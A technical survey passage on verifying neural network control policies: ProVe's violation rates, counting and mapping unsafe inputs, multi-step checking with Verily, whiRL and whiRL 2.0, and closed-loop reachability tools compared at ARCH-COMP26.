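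The requirements compare the scores of actions, which is difficult to do with intervals. Suppose the robot's network had one output for each action, b(x) = ReLU(x − 1) for back and f(x) = ReLU(x − 3) + 1 for forward. The robot takes the action with the higher score, or back if they are equal. This is the same policy as before, because z = b − f. On [2.5, 4], b runs from 1.5 to 3 and f from 1 to 2. These ranges are exact, but they overlap, so they don't show that b is higher at every position. ProVe splits the region and compares the scores in each box. Between 2.5 and 3, b is at least 1.5 and f is 1. Between 3 and 4, b is at least 2 and f is at most 2, so the robot chooses back in both boxes.

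Corsi and colleagues are only partly fair in presenting the overlap as a weakness of earlier verifiers. An engineer can add a final unit that computes b − f, and linear relaxation then settles the robot's case without a split. Corsi and colleagues mention such adaptations but object to the manual work and extra computation.

ProVe uses plain intervals, the crudest bounds available, and compensates by splitting the input region into many small boxes. The boxes are independent, so a GPU can process many in parallel. ProVe removes the boxes in which the requirement certainly holds or certainly fails and splits the rest again. The violation rate is the volume of the failing boxes divided by the volume of the input region.

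For the robot on [1.5, 4], the true violation rate is 20 per cent, because the robot goes forward between 1.5 and 2. After three rounds of halving, 12.5 per cent of the region is certainly unsafe and another 12.5 per cent is undecided. After a fourth round, 18.75 per cent is certainly unsafe and 6.25 per cent is undecided. Halving never lands exactly on x = 2, so part of the region always stays undecided, and ProVe needs a resolution ε at which to stop. For a mobile robot, Corsi and colleagues set ε to the precision of its laser scanner. ProVe's halving formula also leaves a gap on the order of ε between the two halves, so a violation rate of zero proves safety only up to that resolution.

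### What the ProVe experiments found

For aircraft collision avoidance, Corsi and colleagues trained many policies and picked six that all reached the maximum reward but had very different violation rates. The policies had only two requirements: never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. Corsi and colleagues then compared each policy's advice with the correct actions in a published set of dangerous encounters.

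| Violation rate | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

Another model met all 15 of the standard ACAS requirements but still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56 per cent. Meeting the standard list therefore did not guarantee good advice, and two simple requirements identified a good policy almost as well. The evidence is suggestive, but it covers only six selected policies, and the "collisions" are wrong actions in recorded situations rather than simulated crashes. Some correlation is also to be expected, because turning towards a close intruder is presumably wrong according to the data set too.

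The other two tasks were steering a small wheeled robot (a TurtleBot3) to a target without a map, and moving a commercial robot arm. The wheeled robot's policy had 12 inputs and the arm's had 9. Early in training, the policies were mostly safe because they hardly moved. Safety then followed the success rate for a while. Late in training, when the policies had learned shorter and riskier paths, safety dropped in a way the success rate did not show.

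ProVe took 1,163 seconds to check the 15 ACAS requirements, and Neurify took 25,527, about 22 times as long. Much of this difference comes from one requirement, which accounted for three quarters of Neurify's time. Without it, Neurify took 7.5 times as long as ProVe, and ProVe was slower on four requirements. Corsi and colleagues also argued that more refined bounds are hard to calculate in parallel. α,β-CROWN now calculates such bounds in parallel on a GPU, so this reason for using plain intervals is much weaker.

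ProVe also returns the failing boxes, which a simple controller can use while the robot is running. Before each action, the controller checks whether the current state lies in one of them. For the robot arm, this check took less than the 0.01 seconds needed for one movement. But when the violation rate was about 12 per cent, the list of boxes was so long that a full search took about 1.02 seconds, far too slow for the arm.

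### Is the violation rate a probability of failure?

Corsi and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. Their evidence comes from CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must balance a pole. Over 10,000 episodes, the policy rarely came near the states in which it violated the requirement. The same three researchers were more careful in their earlier paper, where they wrote that the rates "do not measure the true probability" of a violation, because some states occur more often than others, and that a rate could be higher or lower than that probability.

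The earlier statement is correct. The violation rate weighs inputs by volume, whereas the probability of failure depends on how often the policy meets them. In the discrete version of the robot's track, the robot stands only at whole-number positions. Its policy has a violation rate of 20 per cent on [1.5, 4], but all the violations lie between 1.5 and 2, where the robot never stands.

The violation rate can also understate the share of decisions that are wrong. Suppose a different policy wrongly chose forward only between 2.95 and 3.05. Its violation rate on the same region would be 4 per cent. But the robot reaches position 3 after every slip from position 2, so it would make one decision at 3 for every ten at 2. One in eleven of its decisions in the region, or 9 per cent, would be wrong.

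In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) correctly interpret the violation rate as the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random from the region causes a violation. No policy visits states in that way, so the violation rate is not the frequency of bad decisions when the policy runs. Even that frequency would not be the probability of a fall, because the robot in the original example can fall without making any bad decision. The violation rate is useful for comparing policies and finding their defects, but it can't support a claim such as "the robot falls in at most 5 per cent of runs".

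### Counting the unsafe inputs

Measuring the unsafe share exactly is harder than finding one unsafe input. Marzari and colleagues describe an exact method that works with any complete verifier. It checks whether a region contains unsafe inputs, safe inputs or both, and splits the region if it contains both. In their example of a small network with two inputs, the method counts 8,951 unsafe points on a grid of 10,201, a violation rate of 87.7 per cent.

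This counting problem is #P-complete. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, while the corresponding NP problems involve deciding whether a solution exists. The proof builds on the encoding of 3-SAT as a network query, in which each solution of the clauses corresponds to exactly one violating input. Counting the violations would therefore count the solutions, and researchers don't expect to find a fast algorithm for that. Even a fast deterministic method guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the right number would imply P = NP, because it would have to distinguish zero violations from one.

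In the experiments, the exact method quickly became impractical. It took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

CountingProVe, the approximate method in the same paper, repeatedly splits the region so that about half of the known violations fall on each side, then keeps one side at random. After s splits, the remaining piece is small enough to count its violations exactly, and multiplying that count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average. The method scales this estimate down by a safety factor, repeats the procedure 350 times and takes the smallest result, which is a valid lower bound with at least 99 per cent probability. Running it on the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violations. For the ACAS Xu requirement that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score, it took 246 minutes to bound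 one network's violation rate between 0.45 and 5.01 per cent.

Plain sampling does much better here. In a later paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), Marzari, Corsi and colleagues drew a million random inputs for the same network and requirement, which took 0.6 seconds. They found 99.25 per cent of the inputs safe, a violation rate of 0.75 per cent. The usual 99 per cent confidence interval for a sample of this size is about 0.02 percentage points either way. Formal methods are worth the extra computation when the question is whether the rate is exactly zero, or where the unsafe inputs are.

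### Mapping the unsafe regions

ε-ProVe, which the same later paper introduces, returns a list of boxes rather than a single number. It follows the branch-and-bound scheme but replaces the calculated output range with a sampled one. In each box it tries 3,500 random inputs. If all of them are safe it marks the box as safe, if all are unsafe it marks it as unsafe, and otherwise it splits the box, down to a smallest size ε.

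A sampled range is always too narrow, so the method is not sound. Its guarantee comes from a 1942 statistical result. If at most a fraction R of a box is safe, the probability that n random inputs from it are all safe is at most Rⁿ. For R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, this is about 2 in 100 million. Marzari and colleagues can therefore be 99.9 per cent confident, even over thousands of boxes, that no box marked safe is more than 0.5 per cent unsafe.

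ε-ProVe can still miss small defects. If the robot's network wrongly chose forward only between 3.4000 and 3.4001, there is a 79 per cent probability that all 3,500 samples from [2.5, 4] would miss the defect and ε-ProVe would report the whole region as safe.

The method also guarantees that its boxes cover a minimum share of the safe area, but this guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs d grows. If the safe area consists of boxes at least kε wide, the method finds at least a fraction ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of it. For k = 10 this is 64 per cent with two inputs, 33 per cent with five and less than 1 per cent with the 22 inputs of a navigation policy. In practice the method did far better. On one such policy it took about a minute to find safe boxes covering 64.7 per cent of the region, close to the 67.6 per cent estimated from sampling to be safe.

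RF-ProVe, from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), trains a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, on labelled samples. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes that contain only the wanted kind of input and draws fresh samples to check them.

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare both sampling methods with an exact method and PREMAP, a sound method that uses linear relaxation. The tasks are VCAS (a vertical collision avoidance system), CartPole, spacecraft landing, and Dubin's rejoin, in which an aircraft has to join another in formation. Coverage is the share of the unsafe set that a method finds, and error is the share of its result that lies outside the unsafe set.

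| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
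| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, ε-ProVe is almost 10,000 times as fast as the exact method, mostly because it doesn't have to map the whole unsafe set. PREMAP leaves a tenth of that set unmapped and is already about 500 times as fast as the exact method, with no error. ε-ProVe also gives up soundness by sampling, which adds a further factor of 20. Sampling helps less on the harder tasks, and on Dubin's rejoin ε-ProVe is only two and a half times as fast as PREMAP, though it covers more.

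An engineer who wants to retrain a policy where it fails can work with a map of three quarters of the unsafe set. But a controller that blocks the policy's actions only in the mapped regions would still allow unsafe actions in the remaining quarter. For such a controller, it is better to map the safe regions with a sound method and block the policy everywhere else, although this also blocks some safe actions.

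## Extending the solver from one decision to whole runs

A map of unsafe inputs covers one decision at a time, but the robot near the drop can fall even if no individual decision is bad. To find such a fall, a solver needs a description of both the network and the environment. Three tools from overlapping teams combine the two: Verily (Kazak and colleagues), whiRL (Eliyahu and colleagues) and whiRL 2.0 (Amir and colleagues). Each encodes several consecutive decisions in one query and passes it to the solver Marabou.

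### Policy and environment in one formula

The tools treat the policy and environment together as a transition system whose states are the possible inputs to the network. A condition I(x) is true if a run can start in state x. A transition relation T(x, x′) is true if the network's action in x can lead to x′ in one step, given some possible response from the environment.

For the robot, the states are positions, the only initial state is 2, and

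T(x, x′) = (z(x) < 0 and x′ = x + 1) or (z(x) ≥ 0 and (x′ = x − 1 or x′ = x + 1)).

The option x′ = x + 1 in the second half of the formula represents the wheels slipping. Without this option, the formula would describe a robot whose wheels never slip.

For a safety property, the engineer adds a condition B(x) that is true in bad states, here x ≥ 4. A run of k states violates the property if

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)),

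where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". In all three tools, k counts states, so a run of k states has k − 1 steps.

Because T depends on what the network does, the query needs a copy of the network for each state. The tool places k copies side by side and treats them as one large network. Extra conditions tie each copy's input to the input and output of the copy before it. The solver then handles an ordinary query on a single network, but that network has k · n units and a worst case of 2ᵏⁿ combinations.

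### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking searches for violating runs of at most k states. For the robot with slips, k = 2 allows one step, which leads to position 1 or 3, so the solver returns UNSAT. With k = 3, it finds the violating run 2, 3, 4. An UNSAT result therefore rules out only violations of at most k states. Engineers usually start with a small k and increase it while time permits.

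For a liveness property, the solver looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, since the system could repeat that loop forever. The formula replaces the condition on bad states with the conditions that none of the k states is good and that the last state equals an earlier one. Suppose the robot without slips should eventually visit position 3. The run 2, 1, 2 forms a loop that never visits position 3, which refutes the property at k = 3.

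Some violations never form a loop. The video policy Pensieve, for instance, takes the number of remaining pieces of video as an input, and this number falls with every step, so no state recurs. For such systems, Eliyahu and colleagues check "bounded liveness", which fails if a run goes through a set number of consecutive states without reaching a good one.

### k-induction

whiRL 2.0 proves properties for runs of any length using k-induction, which drops the requirement that the states begin at an initial state. For safety, the solver looks for k consecutive states that are not bad, followed by a bad one. If no such sequence exists and bounded model checking finds no bad state among the first k states of any run, the property holds for every run, because the first bad state would have to come after k states that are not bad.

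For the robot without slips, k = 1 is enough to prove that x stays below 4. The robot moves forward from positions below 2, ending below 3, and moves back from positions at 2 or beyond. So no step takes it from below 4 to 4 or beyond, and it starts below 4.

With slips, the solver finds the step from 3 to 4. That result alone would be inconclusive, since the query doesn't show that the robot can reach 3. Bounded model checking finds the complete run from 2.

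For liveness, the solver looks for k consecutive states that are all not good. Suppose the robot never slips and should go back repeatedly, so the good states are those with x ≥ 2. At k = 2, the solver finds positions 0 and 1, where the robot goes forward twice. At k = 3, a violation would need x₁ + 2 < 2, which makes the starting position x₁ negative. The track begins at 0, so the solver returns UNSAT and the property holds.

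The proof shows that the robot goes back at least once in every three moves, which is stronger than showing that it goes back again and again. Every liveness proof of this kind includes such a bound. If the track extended infinitely far to the left, the robot would still eventually go back from any starting position. But for every k there would be a position from which it first makes k forward moves, so the solver would never reach a proof.

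whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods. It first searches for a violation with bounded model checking, then tries a proof by k-induction, and raises k by one if neither settles the question.

### Finding an invariant

For some true safety properties, k-induction fails at every k. Suppose the model leaves out the left end of the track, and the robot, which starts at 2, must never stand at 0. The robot never reaches 0, but for every k the solver finds the sequence −k, …, −2, −1, 0 as a counterexample to the induction step. No run reaches −1, but the query doesn't exclude it.

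An invariant solves this problem. The set x ≥ 1 contains the starting position, and the robot cannot leave the set. Between 1 and 2 the robot goes forward, and a step back from 2 or beyond leaves it at 1 or beyond. The solver can confirm this with a single-step query, with or without slips. Since 0 lies outside the set, the robot never reaches it.

Finding an invariant is much harder than checking a proposed one, and Amir and colleagues note that it is undecidable in general. Their tool therefore has the user choose a quantity, such as the network's output, and then runs a binary search for the value at which the query changes from SAT to UNSAT.

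Amir and colleagues call the resulting thresholds invariants, but the two searches they run on the congestion controller Aurora use only one copy of the neural network and no transition relation, so they are numerical versions of a single-decision check. One search finds the largest cut in sending rate that Aurora can make in a single decision under excellent network conditions. The other finds how heavy congestion must be before Aurora always lowers its rate. Both took a few seconds.

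These thresholds still showed that policies with similar average rewards can behave quite differently outside their training data. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora to similar rewards. In some, the failure to slow down occurred only when the highest recent congestion reading was at least twice the lowest, while in others it depended on the absolute readings.

Zhu and colleagues use invariants in the full sense, as shields that restrict what a network may do while it is running.

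### Why computer networks suited the method

The three main test systems are policies for managing computers and networks. Aurora (48 units) decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet, Pensieve (384 units) chooses the resolution of the next four seconds of video, and DeepRM (20 units) assigns waiting jobs to a computing cluster. Eliyahu and colleagues list ten more policies of this kind, the largest with about 1,500 units.

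Their inputs also make the transition relation easy to write. Aurora receives three measurements for each of its last ten changes of sending rate, or 30 numbers in total. Two of the measurements concern delay, and the third, the "sending ratio", compares how fast packets leave with how fast they arrive. After each decision, the oldest three numbers drop out, the others move along by one place and three new ones come in. The engineer only has to specify this shift, without modelling the internet.

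This sliding window also reduces the search. Five consecutive states have 150 input values, but neighbouring histories overlap, so only 42 can vary independently. A loop of two states is even more restricted, since its history must alternate between two sets of three measurements.

DeepRM fits this description less well. Its input is a picture of the cluster's schedule, with at least 2,400 values for two resources and a queue of five jobs. The queries still took only seconds, because each requirement fixes most of these values. Kazak and colleagues found that some of the remaining values, which seem to matter only for display, could trigger a bad decision on their own.

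### What the three tools found

Most of the results appear below. "Lowest" and "highest" refer to video resolution. "Heavy loss" means packets leave at least twice as fast as they arrive while delays stay short.

| System | Requirement | Tool | Outcome | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | Cluster half full, five small jobs waiting: schedule one | Verily | violated | 2 | seconds |
| DeepRM | Cluster empty, one large job waiting: schedule it | Verily | held | 2 | seconds |
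| DeepRM | Cluster full: schedule nothing | Verily | violated | 2 | seconds |
| DeepRM | Queue of identical jobs: job 2 scores higher than waiting | whiRL 2.0 | proved | 1 | seconds |
| Pensieve | Good conditions, one piece left: choose highest | Verily | violated | 2 | 100 minutes |
| Pensieve | Poor conditions: choose lowest | Verily | violated | 2 | 100 minutes |
| Pensieve | Good conditions: don't choose lowest throughout | whiRL | violated | 2 to 8 | seconds to an hour |
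| Pensieve | Poor conditions: don't stay above lowest throughout | whiRL | no violation found | 2 to 8 | seconds to an hour |
| Pensieve | Poor conditions: never choose highest | whiRL 2.0 | proved under assumptions | 1 | 20 minutes |
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually change the rate | whiRL | no violation found | up to 10 | seconds |
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually raise the rate | whiRL | violated | 2 | seconds |
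| Aurora | Heavy loss: lower the rate at once | whiRL | violated | 1 | seconds |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: eventually lower the rate | whiRL | no violation found | up to 8 | seconds to hours |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: eventually lower the rate | whiRL 2.0 | proved | 5 | 4.5 hours |

Verily was the first of the three tools and introduced the formulas for bounded model checking, but its experiments barely used them. Eliyahu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on Verily, say that its results amount to checks of a single decision. This is true even of its one liveness property, which concerned Custard, an earlier congestion controller. Kazak and colleagues asked whether Custard could stay stuck at a low sending rate, with every measurement constant and the network choosing no change. The state in such a loop never changes, so the solver needs only one copy of the network to search for it.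 Verily found no such state, and each query took about a minute.

The Aurora results do involve whole runs. Under excellent network conditions, whiRL found a loop in which Aurora keeps lowering its sending rate until it reaches the minimum and then stays there. This defect is serious because the connection would never use the available capacity. A single-decision check can't establish this kind of failure, since one unnecessary cut does little harm if the next decision reverses it.

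whiRL searched for loops in which Aurora ignores heavy loss forever. It found none up to k = 8 and timed out at k = 9 after 24 hours, so a longer loop remained possible. whiRL 2.0 ruled this out using k-induction at k = 5. Because Aurora may start in any state, the two queries differ only in that whiRL's also required the states to form a loop. Without that requirement, an UNSAT answer is stronger because it rules out every sequence of five states in which Aurora fails to lower its rate under heavy loss. Aurora therefore lowers its rate within five decisions, though not necessarily at once.

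Amir and colleagues also report a proof, at k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate under excellent conditions. They say this is the property Eliyahu and colleagues formulated, but whiRL had refuted that property at the same k. Both results can't be true of the same network, because the proof rules out loops like the one whiRL found. Their conference slides list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties, so the proof may be of eventual change, the weaker one, for which whiRL had found no violation. But the paper's appendix states the stronger one. Until someone repeats the query, only the proof about heavy loss is safe to rely on.

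The Pensieve proof covers less than its description suggests. Amir and colleagues describe the requirement as lowering the resolution when conditions are poor, but the formula in their appendix only rules out choosing the highest resolution. The proof also assumes that the last eight pieces of video all took the same time to download, between 4 and 15 seconds, and checks these times in steps of 0.1 seconds. It therefore doesn't cover a history that alternates between 5 and 12 seconds. Because k = 1, the proof applies to single decisions.

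For DeepRM, the proof showed that whenever the queue contains five identical jobs, the network ranks scheduling job 2 above waiting, no matter how full the cluster is, so it never waits. The counterexamples that Verily and whiRL had found for a full cluster were therefore typical of the policy rather than rare exceptions. Showing this took a proof of the opposite property, because a single counterexample doesn't reveal how common a failure is.

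Eliyahu and colleagues also ran whiRL during training. Aurora met two of its four requirements after the first of seven training episodes and never met the other two. The researchers suggest that the reward penalises some failures heavily and others hardly at all. If so, the reward needs to change, since further training would not help.

The running times depend on much more than the number of units. Eight copies of Pensieve have 3,072 units, and whiRL finished those queries in about an hour, but it had not finished after a day on nine copies of Aurora, which have only 432 units. This is probably because the Pensieve queries start from a nearly empty history and fix some of the inputs, whereas Aurora may start in any state.

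Each of the three teams changed at least one policy before checking it. Aurora and Custard used tanh functions, so the researchers retrained them with ReLU units and obtained similar rewards. For whiRL, Eliyahu and colleagues also replaced the random choices of Pensieve and DeepRM with deterministic ones. They add that their queries leave out the hand-written rules that can override the network in some of these systems. The violations are defects of the networks tested, but not necessarily of the systems people would deploy.

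### Reinfier and other successors

Writing k copies of a network and their connecting conditions by hand is tedious. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reinfier, a tool that makes this easier. An engineer writes a short script in the DRLP language, with the assumptions in one part, the expected results in another and k as a variable. Reinfier then translates the script for an existing verifier, such as Marabou.

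Reinfier also searches for "breakpoints", the parameter values at which a requirement switches between holding and failing. This extends the binary search in whiRL 2.0 to any number in a requirement. For the robot, the requirement "go back from every position at or beyond c" has its breakpoint at c = 2. During training, breakpoints can show progress that a yes-or-no answer would miss. Suppose a network's output should always exceed 0. An early version's output might only be guaranteed to exceed −5, and a later version's to exceed −2. Both fail the requirement, but the later one is closer to meeting it.

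A companion tool, Reintrainer, uses these distances in training. It changes the reward according to how badly the policy violates a requirement, trains further, and repeats this until Reinfier proves that the policy meets the requirement. Yang and colleagues tested it on six standard control tasks with one requirement each. Reintrainer's policies met the requirement in all six tasks, while policies from ordinary training met it in three.

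Yang and colleagues also claim significantly better rewards in every task, but their results don't support this. All methods scored the same on two of the tasks. On a third, where a car must climb out of a valley, Reintrainer averaged −101.9 and ordinary training −103.8, with standard deviations of about 7 and 9.

Other successors use verification to choose between policies or to explain them. Yang and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Guy Amir, Davide Corsi and others used verifiers to select the best available policy for robot navigation, then trained it further. They also describe UINT, a tool from the same year that turns questions about why a network makes its decisions into solver queries.

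Raising k still makes the queries harder to solve. In 2019, Kazak and colleagues suggested that solvers reuse work from smaller values of k. The 2026 extension of Marabou by Elsaleh and colleagues reuses conflicts from one query in later queries on the same network, provided that the later query is at least as narrow. Something similar should work for liveness proofs by k-induction, because the query for k + 1 includes all the conditions of the query for k. However, the solver would have to carry conflicts over to a larger network, because each increase in k adds another copy of the original network.

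### No probabilities, and an environment someone has to define

A transition relation records which moves are possible but not how likely they are, so the solver returns the run 2, 3, 4 however rare slips are. If the engineer allows slips in the model, the robot always fails the check, and if the engineer forbids them, the proof doesn't apply to the real robot, which can slip.

The result can be even more misleading for liveness properties. Suppose the robot whose wheels can slip should eventually visit position 3. The solver returns a counterexample, the loop 2, 1, 2, in which the wheels never slip. But the probability that they never slip during an infinite run is zero, and the robot reaches position 3 with probability 1.

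An engineer can partly get around this by limiting the number of slips. If each state also records how many slips have occurred and T allows only one per run, the solver can prove that the robot never falls within that limit, so any fall takes at least two slips. In four steps, the robot has at most four chances to slip, each with probability 0.1, so the probability of two or more slips is at most 5.2 per cent. This is also an upper bound on the probability of a fall, but it is slightly above the required 5 per cent. The true probability is about 2 per cent, since many runs with two slips don't end in a fall. The approach works when failures take several rare events and the maximum allowed probability of failure leaves some margin, but it needs event probabilities, which the solver doesn't use.

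Stochastic policies pose the same difficulty, because each action the policy might choose becomes another possible transition. Eliyahu and colleagues leave such policies to future work and suggest probabilistic model checking for them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Reinfier can't handle randomness over several steps either, and propose over-approximation instead. Over-approximation keeps proofs valid, but even an unlikely action can then produce a counterexample.

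The verdict also depends on how much freedom the engineer gives the environment. In Aurora's transition relation, no equation connects a higher sending rate with longer delays or more loss, so network conditions may stay excellent however fast Aurora sends. A proof under such a loose relation is strong because it covers every real network and many impossible ones, but a counterexample is weaker evidence because it may need a response that no real network would give. The Pensieve proof restricts the environment too much, because its assumptions exclude ordinary variation in download times.

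Finally, the solver limits which environments an engineer can describe. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend linear or piecewise linear conditions, because almost all network verifiers accept nothing else. Even Pensieve needs a nonlinear condition, since the size of a piece of video equals its download time multiplied by the download speed. Kazak and colleagues avoided the multiplication by running 160 separate queries for each requirement, each with fixed download times, which left all other times unchecked. Fixing values this way isn't practical for a physical system. The motion of a pendulum, for example, depends on the sine of its angle, and both the angle and the speed change at every step.

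## Computing where policy and environment can go together

A pendulum's motion is nonlinear, which makes it hard to handle with a solver that accepts only linear conditions. Reachability analysis can handle such motion by calculating sets of states that enclose it without reproducing it exactly. It starts with the set of all possible initial states and calculates a set that contains every state the system can be in after one decision, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains a bad state, no run can fail within that number of decisions. The sets are called closed-loop reachable sets because the policy and environment form a closed loop, each acting on the other.

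### One step of the calculation

At each step, the verifier first bounds the actions that the network can choose on the current set of states, as it would for a single decision. It then uses the environment's dynamics to calculate every state that those actions can lead to from that set.

Let the robot near the drop start anywhere in [1.5, 2.5], and suppose that its wheels never slip. From positions below 2 it goes forward and ends in [2.5, 3). From 2 or beyond it goes back and ends in [1, 1.5]. The first sets are

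X₀ = [1.5, 2.5], X₁ = [1, 1.5] ∪ [2.5, 3), X₂ = [1.5, 2.5].

After two steps the robot is back in the set it started from, so later steps reach no new states. Together the sets cover [1, 3), which is an invariant, so the robot never falls. A verifier that stores only one interval per step gets [1, 3) after both the first and second steps. In the solver-based approach, someone had to propose an invariant such as x ≥ 1, whereas here the calculation produces one.

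If the wheels can slip, going back from [2, 2.5] can also lead to [3, 3.5]. A second slip takes the robot to [4, 4.5], beyond the edge, so the verdict is "unsafe". This alarm is genuine, but as with an SMT solver, the verdict would be the same however rare slips were.

Physical systems also keep moving between decisions. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) considers policies that read the state at fixed intervals and hold their action constant in between. For each interval, the verifier needs a set containing every possible state at the end, which is the starting point for the next step. It also needs a set containing every state the system can pass through during the interval, because a collision can happen before the end.

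### Why the sets grow too large

The calculated sets are over-approximations, and any error carries over into the starting set for the next step. Suppose a verifier finds every action possible somewhere in the robot's set and applies each one to the whole set. Both actions are possible on [1.5, 2.5], so even without slips it calculates [0.5, 1.5] for back and [2.5, 3.5] for forward, and encloses both in [0.5, 3.5]. The next step gives [−0.5, 4.5], which is longer than the whole track and includes the drop. This is a false alarm, caused by applying both actions to the whole set when the robot goes forward only from positions below 2. Splitting the starting set at 2 removes the false alarm, because each half then has only one possible action.

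The shape of the sets can add error too. A box stores one range per variable. If the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result has sides √2 times as long. After eight turns, the true square is back where it began, but the sides of the box are 16 times too long. Other shapes fit better but take more computation.

| Shape | How it describes a set |
|---|---|
| Box | a range for each variable |
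| Zonotope | a centre plus a sum of line segments, which stays exact when the dynamics turn or stretch it |
| Polynomial zonotope | a zonotope whose segments can also multiply each other, which allows curved edges |
| Star set | a centre plus vectors whose coefficients obey linear inequalities |
| Template polyhedron | an upper limit in each of a fixed list of directions |
| Taylor model | a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error |

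Taylor models can also replace the network. For x in [2, 4], for example, the output of the robot's network stays within 0.25 of x/2 − 0.75, so a straight line with an error interval of ±0.25 can replace it.

Tian and colleagues show how fast the error can build up in POLAR, a tool that encloses both the network and the dynamics in Taylor models. In their example, the state has two variables that both start between 0.7 and 0.9. From the third step to the fourth, the error interval for the network grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, and the interval for the dynamics grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46. Simulated runs stayed in a much smaller region. Each error increases the other, because a network is harder to enclose on a larger set, and a looser enclosure makes the next set larger.

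Splitting the starting set helps, as it does for a single decision, but it has the same drawback when there are many variables. No remedy works in every case because, as Tian and colleagues note, whether a system can reach a given state is undecidable even when explicitly programmed rules control the system.

### How the tools enclose the network

Linear relaxation, which encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines, also works in a closed loop. Marzari and colleagues describe a 2021 analysis of "neural feedback loops" by Michael Everett and others, which embeds the policy in a dynamical system and propagates sets through it using linear approximations. They add that the sets become more conservative as the horizon grows, so the analysis has to split them to stay precise. CROWN-Reach, a newer tool, combines linear bounds from the α,β-CROWN family of methods with Taylor models of the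 environment. In one test, a simulated quadrotor drone with 12 state variables had to reach a certain altitude and stay there. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and proved that the drone does so in just under an hour of computation.

NNV passes star sets through the network layer by layer. A ReLU unit that is active on only part of a set splits the set in two, and keeping both parts gives the exact set of outputs. NNV can instead over-approximate the outputs, which keeps the number of parts from growing. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that the exact method can also construct the complete set of inputs on which a network violates a requirement. For nonlinear dynamics, NNV relies on CORA, a tool that can also analyze both the network and the dynamics itself, using polynomial zonotopes. CORA took 33 seconds to prove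 that the quadrotor meets its requirement.

Because the sigmoid and tanh functions solve simple differential equations, Verisig can rewrite a network that uses them as a dynamical system. A reachability tool for ordinary physical systems can then process the policy and environment together. Verisig's successor, Verisig 2.0, uses Taylor models, as POLAR does. According to Tian and colleagues, Verisig 2.0 doesn't support ReLU networks, and POLAR is slow on networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. They were developing a competing tool, so their account may not be neutral.

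That tool, BBReach, avoids enclosing the network by using a policy trained with an extra first layer, which replaces each state with the grid box it lies in. All states in a box then lead to the same action, so the verifier runs the network only once per box. Tian and colleagues report tighter reachable sets and shorter verification times than competing tools, with similar rewards. The method can't verify an existing policy trained without this layer.

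### The 2026 ARCH competition

The developers of these tools compare them every year at ARCH, a workshop on verifying systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the eighth competition for systems with neural network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table shows a selection, with times in seconds. A dash means the tool has no entry.

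| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.5 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | violated, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
| Airplane | 12 | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | – | violated, 1.9 |
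| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | unknown, 9.5 |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 33 | proved, 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown, 95 | – | – | unknown, 7.5 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

Since an over-approximation can't confirm a violation, the tools look for violations by simulation. CORA simulates random runs, and if one breaks the requirement, it repeats that run with sets to confirm the violation.

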